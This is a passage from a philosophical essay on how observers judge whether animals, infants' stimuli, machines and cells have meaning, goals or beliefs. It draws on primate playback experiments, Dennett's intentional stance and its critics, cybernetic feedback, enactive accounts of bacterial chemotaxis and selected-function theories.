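Zuberbühler (2000) kept the sound the same and changed its meaning, which none of the three Diana monkey conditions above did. The sound was the alarm call that guinea fowl give to leopards and sometimes to humans. Diana monkeys normally react to it as if there were a leopard. Zuberbühler first played sounds of a leopard to some groups and sounds of a human to others, and then played the same guinea fowl alarms to both. The monkeys' responses depended on which predator was the likely cause of the birds' alarm. A fixed link from the bird call to a movement can't explain this. But the first sound might have put the monkeys in a state that shaped their next response, and Zuberbühler discusses associative learning and specialised learning programmes as alternatives to causal reasoning.

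Experience can also change what a sound means to a listener. *Bioacoustic Field Research* describes an experiment with Diana monkeys, which respond differently to two predators. They call loudly at leopards, which tend to leave once a monkey has detected them, but slip away silently from chimpanzees. Leopards also attack chimpanzees, and chimpanzees scream when they see a leopard. When researchers played these screams, the monkeys switched from silence to loud alarm calls in about half of the cases. Groups that lived in the core of the chimpanzees' territory, and presumably knew chimpanzees better, were more likely to switch.

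Cheney and Seyfarth found a social example in baboons. They waited until a high-ranking female had threatened or chased a lower-ranking one, and later played the attacker's scream to the victim. A baboon often screams when a superior attacks her and then redirects her aggression at a subordinate, so the scream may be a threat to the victim. In 15 pairs of females, the victim looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the attacker had grunted to her after the fight. Her response after a grunt was statistically indistinguishable from her response when there had been no recent fight. Approaching the victim without grunting did not have the same effect, though that comparison included only five victims.

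These grunts look like apologies, and Cheney and Seyfarth considered whether they are. An attacker might grunt because she wants to ease her victim's anxiety. Or she might be in a friendly mood and want to handle the victim's infant, and the victim might have learned that females who grunt rarely attack. The playbacks test only the listener, so they can't show which explanation is right. Cheney and Seyfarth think that monkeys' calls inform listeners although the callers do not intend to inform anybody. This fits Bennett's doubts about Tom, the imaginary monkey whose calls might have been meant to change a companion's beliefs. Research suggests, however, that chimpanzees give some alarm and food calls voluntarily to change what others do.

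Forty years after the vervet experiment, Fischer reviewed it and a reanalysis of the original recordings that included similar-sounding calls given in aggression. Listeners seem to cope with the similarity between the calls. In South Africa, vervets that heard a male's "leopard" bark in quiet conditions responded as if to a predator and looked around for more information, but they did not do so during an encounter with a rival group. Fischer concludes that monkeys are much more flexible in understanding calls than in producing them. In another review, Snowdon notes that researchers have found clear predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

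### Bonobos and the limits of observation

A listener might learn from a leopard alarm that a leopard is near, or only that the caller is afraid. The 1980 experiment showed that the three types of call differ in more than strength, but it did not rule out that each expresses its own kind of fear. Lahiff, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, investigated this question with Kanzi, a bonobo who had used printed symbols with his human caretakers for four decades.

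Kanzi heard a recorded bonobo call and then chose one of three symbols on a touchscreen. He matched alarm calls to "scare" and to "snake" more often than the 33% expected by chance, whether or not he knew the caller. He did not match food calls to "food" or "surprise", although he had just shown that he could match these symbols to the spoken words.

The researchers conclude that alarm calls bring both fear and a threatening object to mind. The evidence for the object is weaker than the evidence for fear. The wrong answers were drawn from everyday objects that did not frighten Kanzi and actions such as "tickle" and "groom", so "snake" may have been the only frightening choice on the screen. He could have picked it because the call evoked fear, without thinking of a snake. A better test would offer both "snake" and another danger as choices, after playing a call given in response to one of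 them. The sample is also a single animal, because no other has Kanzi's training.

Lahiff and colleagues describe a better test of whether a call refers to an object or expresses a feeling. Wild Japanese tits have a special alarm call for snakes. After hearing it, they approached a stick that moved like a snake along the ground or up a tree trunk. They did not approach after other calls, or when the stick swung in a way that was unlike a snake. General fear would not explain why the birds approached the stick only when it moved like a snake.

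Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, relied on observation alone. They recorded the circumstances in which wild bonobos called and used these to infer what the calls meant, much as a linguist might infer a word's meaning from the words around it. They then asked whether two calls in quick succession combine into a new meaning, as words do in a phrase. On their reading, a high hoot means roughly "pay attention to me" and a low hoot "I am excited", but together they mean that the caller is in distress.

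The researchers described 735 calls or pairs of calls by 30 animals using 336 features, such as what the caller was doing and how its audience behaved next. A statistical technique then placed calls with similar circumstances close together on a map, and the researchers treated distance on the map as difference in meaning. Townsend told Scientific American, in *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, that he hoped others would adopt the approach, which is far more efficient than playback.

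Wartel, Lind and colleagues challenged the result in *Structure without semantics* (August 2026). They replaced every feature with a coin toss, so that the calls had no connection with their circumstances, and ran the analysis on 10,000 such datasets. It should have found a significant result in about 5% of them, but found one in 34.5%. When they also kept the gaps in the original records, the figure rose to 84.3%. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls, and about 26% of the shuffled datasets separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did (p = 0.2597).

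This removes the statistical support for the original claim, but it doesn't show that the calls mean nothing. A test of all 336 features together could easily miss a real connection with a few of them. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses a separate rival to the claim about combinations, the view that some pairs of animal calls are just two messages in a row. If a bird gives an alert and then a call to gather, its listeners have reason to mob a predator even if neither call modifies the other.

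Even a statistically sound map would only show a human reader what each call is evidence of. To learn what a call means to a bonobo, we need to know how bonobos respond because of the call. The data include the audience's behaviour, but the audience could also see and hear whatever prompted the caller, and may have been responding to that instead. Seyfarth and colleagues used a loudspeaker to remove this difficulty. The bonobo study suggests how hard it is in practice to gather Bennett's telling cases without interfering.

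### Infants as interpreters

In the animal experiments, people judge whether a monkey's behaviour has meaning. Other experiments examine how people make such judgements. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a film in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the barrier disappeared. The small circle then either made the same jump or moved straight to the larger circle.

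The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight movement was new to them and infants usually look longer at what is new. A comparison group that had watched the circle jump from the start with nothing in its way showed no such preference. Both groups saw the same movement, so the difference must come from what the jump had been for. The infants apparently expected the circle to take the most efficient route to its goal, which means that they grouped movements by what they achieve rather than by their shape.

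The paper's title borrows Dennett's phrase for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper by two of the same researchers, makes a weaker claim. It compares two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and the goal, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions the chicken's mind. It argues that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, and that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires develop out of them. This is a lower-level account of the infants' behaviour than one in which they attribute beliefs and desires, and the looking times are compatible with both.

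They also report evidence of the same ability at nine months. Surian and Geraci list further studies in which infants reasoned about the goals of a box or a shapeless furry object. They consider it well established that adults readily attribute minds to geometric shapes, but far from clear that young infants attribute more than goals to them.

Another way to treat something as an agent is to assume that it is attending to something. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, distinguishes this from seeing it as pursuing a goal. In 1998 Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey tested when infants make this assumption, using an unfamiliar furry object. For some infants, the object beeped when they babbled and flashed a light when they moved, while for others it beeped and flashed regardless of what they did. The object then turned to one side.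 Twelve-month-olds tended to look where it had turned, as they would follow a person's gaze, if it had a face or had responded to them, but tended not to if it had neither a face nor a history of responding.

Infants are more selective when they only watch an object respond to somebody else. Beier and Carey (2013) found that infants' reactions then depend on the social context as well as the timing. Beier and Carey conclude that this involves a different mechanism from the one that handles an object's responses to the infant.

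### What triggers an attribution and what justifies it

The circle in Gergely's film had no goal. Somebody had drawn its path and the barrier separately, and if the barrier had vanished midway, the circle would still have jumped. The infants used the right kind of evidence, because they related the movement to its circumstances, but they had seen very little of it. If a program steered the circle around whatever obstacle a viewer put in its way, the case for a goal would be stronger, even though an infant might not be able to tell the program's display from the film.

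A face is much worse evidence because it is an intrinsic property of the object and doesn't show how the object's inputs are related to its outputs. Infants do well to react to faces, since most things with faces in their surroundings are people or animals, but a face painted on a ball has the same effect. Responding in turn is better evidence because it is a relation between input and output, though one simple enough that a switch that reacts to sound could produce it.

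Experiments on infants and adults therefore show what prompts people to see an agent, and how early in life, but not whether an agent is there. To find that out, we have to change the system's circumstances and see what it does, as the playback experiments did. Scientists are exposed to the same triggers as everybody else, especially when a signal resembles speech. *Aping Language* (Rendall, 2021) describes how the vervet paper started a long search for semantics and then syntax in the calls of other species, and the bonobo dispute is part of that search. A chatbot's fluent sentences are a strong trigger of the same kind.

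People can also fail to recognize an agent. The leopard test doesn't require a face or a quick reply, so a system with neither might pass it without anyone seeing it as an agent.

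## Prediction as the ground for ascribing beliefs and desires

An observer who doesn't know whether something is an agent can treat it as one and see whether that helps predict its behaviour. Daniel Dennett built an account of belief on this idea. He developed it over more than twenty years and changed his mind about how much a successful prediction shows.

Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), dealt with events inside the head. Suppose a neurologist finds a signal in a mouse's brain that cats normally cause. If the signal sends the mouse running to its hole, she has a reason to say that it means "cat". If it makes the mouse walk up and start nibbling, she could just as well call it a food signal. Dennett held that the content of an inner event depends both on its normal causes and on whether its effects are appropriate to the animal's needs. On this view, an observer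 assigns content to make sense of what the nerve does, so the neurologist would not find it by looking more closely at the nerve. He expected natural selection to explain why the signal leads to suitable behaviour.

### Three ways to predict a chess move

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett turned from inner events to whole systems. He asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, called *stances*. From the *physical stance*, we use the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we use what we know about how the computer is meant to work and assume it isn't broken. From the *intentional stance*, we ask what a rational agent with the computer's goals and information would do.

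Suppose the computer's rook can take your knight, but one of your pawns guards the knight. By the usual count, a rook is worth five points and a knight three.

| Stance | How you reach a prediction |
|---|---|
| Physical | You calculate how the voltages in the circuits change from the moment you enter your move until the computer prints its reply. |
| Design | You know that the program compares its moves by adding up the pieces after your best reply. Taking the knight wins three points and loses five, which is worse than a quiet move that loses nothing. |
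| Intentional | The computer wants to win and knows that the pawn guards the knight. A sensible player would not give up a rook for a knight. |

All three stances predict that the rook will leave the knight alone. But if the program ignores your reply when it adds up the pieces, it will count only the three points it gains and take the knight. The design stance would then predict the move correctly, while the intentional stance would not. Only the physical stance can predict that a loose wire will stop the computer from printing any move.

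The physical stance is the most reliable, but nobody could use it to predict a whole chess game. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so their opponents had to use the intentional stance. The intentional stance often fails to single out one move, but he later estimated that it can usually rule out about ninety percent of the legal moves.

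We also predict what animals will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having read about maze experiments. Dennett argued that Skinner's experiments relied on such predictions too, but hid them by leaving the animal only one movement that would get it food. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and we move the bar an inch further away. If Skinner's law connects a stimulus with a bodily movement, the mouse should poke its nose into empty air, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

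A behaviourist could answer that the response is whatever pushes the bar down. Dennett next imagined a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two drawings. If training had tied his response to the actual lengths, he should be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. We expect it to fool him, so we need to mention how long the drawings look to him. Dennett ran neither experiment and relied on readers to share his expectations, but both experiments, like the leopard test, separate what the subject is trying to do from the movement or physical result that usually goes with it.

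At this stage, Dennett defined an *intentional system* as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He said this definition leaves open whether such a system, including the chess computer, really has them. Calling the ascribed states "belief-analogues" would not change the predictions.

### The Martian and the thermostat

Dennett had earlier left the question open, but in *True Believers* (1981) he held that anything we can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He also gave rules for making the predictions. We first credit the system with the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. We also credit it with the desires it ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation,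 such as that somebody lied to the person. We then work out from these beliefs and desires what it would be reasonable for the system to do.

The danger of ascribing beliefs and desires wherever they predict behaviour is that everything will qualify. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. However, this seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be so good at physics that they could predict us without it.

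Dennett imagined such a Martian watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian predicts every movement of the broker's fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the Martian misses a real pattern if it does not see that the broker, like many other people, could have placed the order with many different movements, and that the market would have reacted in much the same way.

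In a second story, the Martian competes against a human to predict what will happen after they both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She asks somebody she calls "dear", who is coming home within the hour with the boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. The human does none of these calculations, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

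The Martian need not be wrong about any particular event. It could even calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand. But it has no reason to group these cases together, just as Bennett's physiologist could predict an animal's muscle movements without seeing that they would all help it escape. Dennett also admitted that the contest has a flaw, because a Martian who bets with a human is already treating at least one human as having beliefs. He concluded that the Martians might fail to apply the intentional stance to us, but must apply it to themselves if they observe, predict and communicate.

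A thermostat barely passes Dennett's test. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. But the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the device makes its belief a belief about heat, so we can say only that it believes something is too high or too low.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also learns to buy the cheapest fuel and check the windows for draughts. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the device could do without being rebuilt, so there are fewer things that its states could be about, until only one interpretation is practical. Dennett saw no point at which real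 belief begins. Bennett, however, excluded the simple thermostat, and he complained that the intentional stance lacked a theory of when behaviour justifies it.

Dennett's example of the improved thermostat supports his case better than his definition does. The definition relies only on successful prediction, which may depend on who is predicting. The example concerns how easily a device could be moved to another job, which depends on the device and its surroundings.

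### Patterns with mistakes in them

It may still seem odd to call a pattern real if a perfect physicist can do without it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what makes such a pattern real. He used pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row starts with ten black dots, then ten white, and continues to alternate, forming five black bars. He then added random noise to the pictures, ranging from 1% in one to 50% in another.

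We can describe any such picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or we can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett turned this into a test of patterns. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

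Suppose, roughly, that it takes 50 bits to state the rule and the number of exceptions. One way to identify the exceptions is to give the position of each exception in 10 bits, which is enough to number 900 dots. A method that uses fewer bits is to number every possible set of *k* exceptions and send the number of the right set. This takes about log₂ C(900, *k*) bits, where C(900, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* dots out of 900.

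| Exceptions | Rule and positions | Rule and economical code | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | 120 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 950 bits | 468 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 bits | 775 bits | 900 bits |
| 297 (33%) | 3,020 bits | 868 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 bits | 945 bits | 900 bits |

When 10% of the dots are wrong, describing the bars with the second method cuts the description almost in half, though somebody who knew only the first method would conclude that the bars don't shorten it at all. Even with a third of the dots wrong, mentioning the bars still makes the description shorter. At 50%, a dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, so no pattern remains.

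Dennett argued that we can't shorten the description of the first picture by calling it "A" and sending only that letter. The name would have to belong to a system that can name every possible picture, and such names would also need 900 bits. The same problem arises with behaviour. "She wants to win" is a short description of a chess player only if the reader already knows chess and how sensible people pursue their goals. We can use that knowledge for everyone we interpret, so it probably still shortens our descriptions enormously, but the dot example doesn't show how to count the knowledge itself towards their length. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since derived a simpler and more exact criterion from the mathematics of compression.

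Dennett also gave an example in which the observer knows all the physics, as the Martian does. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every cell on a grid is either on or off. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. Anyone can use this rule to calculate the next state of the whole grid without error. Some arrangements of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognises such an arrangement can predict its next move by looking for a good chess move. Otherwise, she would have to calculate the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

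### Fiction, pattern or inner cause

Dennett often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and he noted with some amusement that the comparison drew opposite objections. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful but strictly false simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are real. The disagreement is about whether "she believes it will rain" is a convenient fiction, describes a pattern in what she does, or refers to something inside her that causes her to take an umbrella.

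Some of Dennett's earlier remarks suggest the first answer. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011, first published in 1981) quotes him describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" that help us predict and explain actions. By 1991 Dennett was arguing for the second answer. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett pointed out that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. Predictions from beliefs and desires do much better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the patterns existed only in the observer's mind.

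Jerry Fodor defended the third answer. In his view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists in the brain, as sentences in a *language of thought*. Stich recounts Dennett's story against such views. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests Jacques, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four men believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but they learned of it so differently that they are unlikely to share a single inner state. Stich replied that their states only have to be similar enough for our purposes in describing them. This seems right, so the story rules out only the strictest version of the third answer.

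The second answer faces the objection that a pattern cannot cause anything. Dennett imagined a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window, first in New York and then in Tokyo. It would attract a bigger crowd in New York, where more people can read it. Changing the colour or the lettering would matter much less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. We normally find out what causes something by varying one factor and seeing whether the result changes. By this standard, the beliefs of the passers-by are causes.

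Stich had a stronger argument against Dennett. Dennett had admitted that it would be startling to discover that some "people" were puppets controlled by Martians. But we could still predict the puppets as well as before, so if belief is only a matter of predictability, the discovery should not matter. Stich concluded that we care about what goes on inside a believer. Dennett could answer that there is an agent behind the puppet's behaviour, and that we were wrong only about where it is. That answer would preserve the link between predictable behaviour and an agent with beliefs, but it would also concede that we cannot learn whose beliefs the puppet's movements express just by predicting them.

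There may also be more than one pattern. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her behaviour well in the long run and treats the failures as noise, but their predictions sometimes differ, even on important matters. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them had found her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison made the disagreement look too trivial, because using a different temperature scale never changes what someone predicts.

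### People who reason badly

If we credit people with the beliefs they ought to have, it is hard to see how we can describe their mistakes. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. Stich objected that people fall short of this all the time and still have beliefs. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change from a quarter, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

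A second case concerns Oscar, an engineer whose job is to stop dangerous operations at a factory. Before an explosion there, his data implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning. Nobody could have known that the data implied it, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. If Oscar believed everything that followed from his data, he would have known of the danger and we could blame him. Stich thought that if we gave up the ordinary notion of belief, we could no longer excuse people like Oscar on the ground that they did not know. He thought it would also make nonsense of the psychology of reasoning, which studies how people's inferences go wrong.

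Dennett had already discussed irrationality in 1971, arguing that when a prediction fails, we first ask whether the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and question her rationality only later. If somebody sincerely contradicts himself, there may be no coherent way to say what he believes. Dennett compared this to a population of poor chess players whose games contain an average of three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that they are playing chess and making mistakes, not that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. In later work that Stich quotes, Dennett allowed that we learn from experience how people tend to go wrong, but he still thought of this knowledge as an addition to a framework of rational norms.

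Stich proposed that when we say what somebody believes, we identify her state by its similarity to one we might be in, without relying on an ideal of rationality. This explains why we easily understand the boy's mistake, which we could have made ourselves, and why we struggle to say what a severely deluded person believes. It also means that we may be unable to describe the beliefs of a creature very unlike us, a consequence Stich accepted.

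Stich's examples refute the strict version of Dennett's view. The chess comparison is still useful, since the boy's answer is a mistake only if he was trying to work out the correct change. But Dennett's best reply comes from his later *Real Patterns*, in which Brown may find some order in what Jones dismisses as noise and so predict some of Jones's errors. Similarly, if the boy always forgets to carry, we can predict his answers better by including this habit in our description of him. We would start by assuming that he is rational and then correct the assumption where he isn't. On this version, we should ascribe the beliefs that belong to the most successful description, even if an ideal agent would not have them.

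### Why the predictions come true

The other objection is that the intentional stance does not explain why its predictions succeed. "She drank because she was thirsty and thought it was water" does not explain how thirst and thoughts move an arm. Dennett agreed, and in 1971 he called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it takes rationality for granted. He was confident that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction is very safe, but it would be equally safe for any Martians we could talk to, so we learn nothing from it about how a human brain multiplies.

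Dennett said that theorists who speak of messages and commands in the brain take out a loan of intelligence. A message needs a reader who understands it, and a theory that relies on such a reader has not yet explained understanding. Theorists repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reader's work without understanding anything. Dennett thought this was a good way to do research, and that programmers already worked this way when they designed a chess computer by starting from what it should consider.

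In *True Believers*, Dennett divided the question of why the intentional strategy works into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is that engineers designed the thermostat, and evolution designed people, to do what suits their purposes. The hard part is how the machinery produces such behaviour, which nobody knew in the case of people. Dennett thought some version of the language of thought would probably turn out to be correct, because brains cope with an almost unlimited variety of new situations and human language is our only model of a system that can represent so much with limited means. But he insisted that this was a separate hypothesis, and that doubting it was no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour.

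He later illustrated the difference with more pictures of dots, in which the black dots were thickest around five points in each row and thinned out gradually on either side. A simple program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although no rule specified ten black dots and then ten white. Similarly, people's behaviour might fit neat sentences about their beliefs even if nothing in their brains resembles those sentences.

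This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only inner sentences could explain the success of the intentional stance. The appeal to evolution is weaker. Stich pointed out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or rational. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to avoid all similar-looking food, even if most of it is harmless. Evolution gives us some reason to expect an animal's behaviour to serve its needs in its usual surroundings, but little reason to expect the animal to think rationally.

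Successful predictions are easy to make in those surroundings, too. Until somebody carries out the leopard test, we can predict the behaviour of even a monkey that only links one smell to one movement by supposing that it wants to avoid leopards. Dennett's demand for a great variety of predictions helps to exclude such a monkey, but it doesn't establish what mechanism produces the behaviour. A machine that looked up a stored response to every possible input could in principle meet the demand.

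## What makes an input significant to a system

Predictions from the intentional stance depend on what we suppose a system wants. For a chess computer, we can take this from the rules of chess, but losing a game doesn't leave the computer any worse off, whereas a dog that misses a meal goes hungry.

The *significance* of an input is the difference it makes to how well the system's goals are served. An input can carry information without being significant. A church bell striking eleven is good evidence of the time, and a dog can hear it, but nothing in the dog's day depends on whether it is eleven o'clock. The sound of a food tin is significant because the dog's dinner depends on that sound.

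An event can also affect a system that can't respond to it. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, give the example of radiation, which they think does not exist from an organism's own viewpoint, even if it kills the organism. By the definition above, radiation is highly significant to any organism that has survival as a goal. The disagreement is partly about words, but if radiation never changes what an animal does, exposure to it can't be evidence that the animal has that goal.

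We also have to say whose goals we mean. Smoke that reaches an alarm matters to the family asleep upstairs, and the manufacturer designed the alarm to warn such families. An inspector who presses the test button wants to hear a noise whether or not there is a fire. The alarm itself will melt if the house burns down, but nothing it does helps it avoid this. For the smoke to mean something *to the alarm*, the alarm must have goals of its own, whatever the family, the manufacturer and the inspector want. Philosophers and scientists have tried to ground such goals in feedback, self-maintenance, natural selection and learning.

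### Steering by feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper classifies a system's behaviour by how its outputs relate to its inputs, regardless of what the system is made of.

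They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but denied that all machines behave purposefully. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. But they considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

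Such a torpedo relies on *negative feedback*, which means it uses signals from the target to reduce its error. Suppose it is heading 20 degrees to the right of the target, and each correction turns it back by half the remaining error. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 30 degrees left of the target, then 45 right, then 67.5 left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills, but we can still tell what the movement was for.

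On this account, an input is significant if it helps the system reduce its error. An observer can test this by moving the target after launch or knocking the torpedo off course, and seeing whether the torpedo corrects its course. A clock whose hands are moved forward an hour makes no such correction and runs on from the new time. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim on the way, so we would have to vary the frog's position before the strike instead. None of these experiments requires us to know the system's history.

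Feedback can give a system a different goal from the one its designer had. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of propellers will steer towards a noisy buoy just as it would towards a ship, although the navy wants it to sink ships. Even if we know exactly what the torpedo steers towards, we may still doubt that a miss is bad for it.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this objection about ten years later. He imagined a human pilot guiding a torpedo. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. If an automatic regulator replaces her, the regulator has no purpose of its own, and Jonas saw no reason why the torpedo as a whole should acquire one. He thought cybernetics had left out need. An animal pursues its prey because it has to eat, and feedback explains only how it stays on course.

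Jonas's story shows that a regulator can serve someone else's purpose, but it leaves open whether a system built from regulators can have purposes of its own, and animals contain many regulators. Jonas also held that we recognise need in other living things only because we are alive ourselves. If so, an observer could not establish need by measurement alone. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed to explain purpose, but argues that more recent work on how organisms are organised succeeds.

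### Food for a living cell

A living cell's chemistry produces the membrane and enzymes that keep that chemistry going, whereas a torpedo's steering does not rebuild its rudder. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the cell's self-production *autopoiesis* and thought it was what made a system alive.

Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, thinks a living system also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to register whether conditions are getting better or worse for it and to regulate itself accordingly. Chemists can make tiny bubbles that produce and repair their own membranes, but these have no metabolism and cannot adapt to their surroundings. Thompson defends the *enactive* view, on which living things give their surroundings significance through what they do to stay alive. On this view, an input is significant to a cell if it helps or threatens the process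 by which the cell maintains itself.

His main example is *chemotaxis*, the movement of bacteria towards some chemicals and away from others. Many bacteria swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella. They keep going in one direction as long as the level of a nutrient is rising. When it falls, they tumble until they happen to face a direction in which it rises again. This can take them a long distance to a better place. They can detect about fifty chemicals, including sugars that attract them and heavy metals that repel them.

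Thompson points out that sucrose is food for such a bacterium because of what it does for the cell as a whole. Nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food, and its ability to bind to molecules in the cell's membrane is not enough. Zlatev, in *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value*, similarly argues that anything without value for an individual is meaningless to it, and that things of equal value form a single category. Such a category can include things of different physical kinds, as Bennett's evidential kinds do.

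An observer can measure whether a chemical helps a cell to live and, separately, whether the cell swims towards it. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that one can occur without the other in *Escherichia coli*. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) summarise his results in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. The bacteria were attracted to some chemicals they could not metabolise, but not to others that they metabolised extensively. Some mutants no longer swam towards certain attractants but could still metabolise them. Adler concluded that the cells respond to how a chemical excites their sensors, regardless of whether it then benefits them.

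Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, is by contrast not attracted to chemicals that resemble its nutrients but that it can't metabolise. If experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that chemical but still swims towards the others. This is the same kind of evidence as in the leopard test, because the cell's response changes with the molecule's effect on it, while the molecule stays the same.

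*E. coli* may not be a pure case either. Adler found that glycerol did not attract it, but Zhulin and collaborators later saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which compares the two kinds of behaviour in a computer model, also notes evidence that metabolism may influence how *E. coli* moves.

An *E. coli* cell that swims towards a chemical that does nothing for its survival is a hard case for the enactive account. We want to say that the cell has made a mistake, but we need a standard for what counts as one. We could use Bennett's comparison set and say that in most similar situations the same swimming would have led to food. This standard requires us to know about the cell's usual surroundings, but not about its ancestors.

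Egbert and colleagues also simulated a bacterium with no sensors. It becomes more likely to tumble as a product of its metabolism accumulates, so it stays put while it is well supplied and swims on when supplies run low. On the enactive account, food would matter to a real cell that worked like this. But a single mechanism explains everything the cell does, so by Bennett's unity condition it has no genuine goals. We can avoid the conflict by using "goal" in a weaker sense in the definition of significance than in Bennett's theory, which allows food to matter to a cell that has no beliefs about it.

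The enactive account has more difficulty explaining why some things matter to people even though they don't help keep them alive. Zlatev gives the example of a handshake and argues that such things get their value from social conventions, which people have to learn before those things can mean anything to them. This is plausible, but it means that self-maintenance cannot fully explain significance, even if significance begins there.

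### Selected function and Swampman

Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look for the missing standard in evolutionary history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's *selected function*, and a heart that stops pumping is failing even if it still makes a noise. The same reasoning applies to mechanisms that respond to inputs. If *E. coli* has its sensors because they led earlier cells to food, then a cell that swims towards a useless chemical has made a mistake.

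Judging significance by selection history can lead to a different conclusion from judging it by the cell's usual surroundings. Suppose somebody floods a pond with the useless chemical, so that bacteria swimming towards it hardly ever find food. The swimming is no longer a way of getting food in their usual surroundings, but the sensors still have the function of finding food, because earlier sensors survived selection by finding it.

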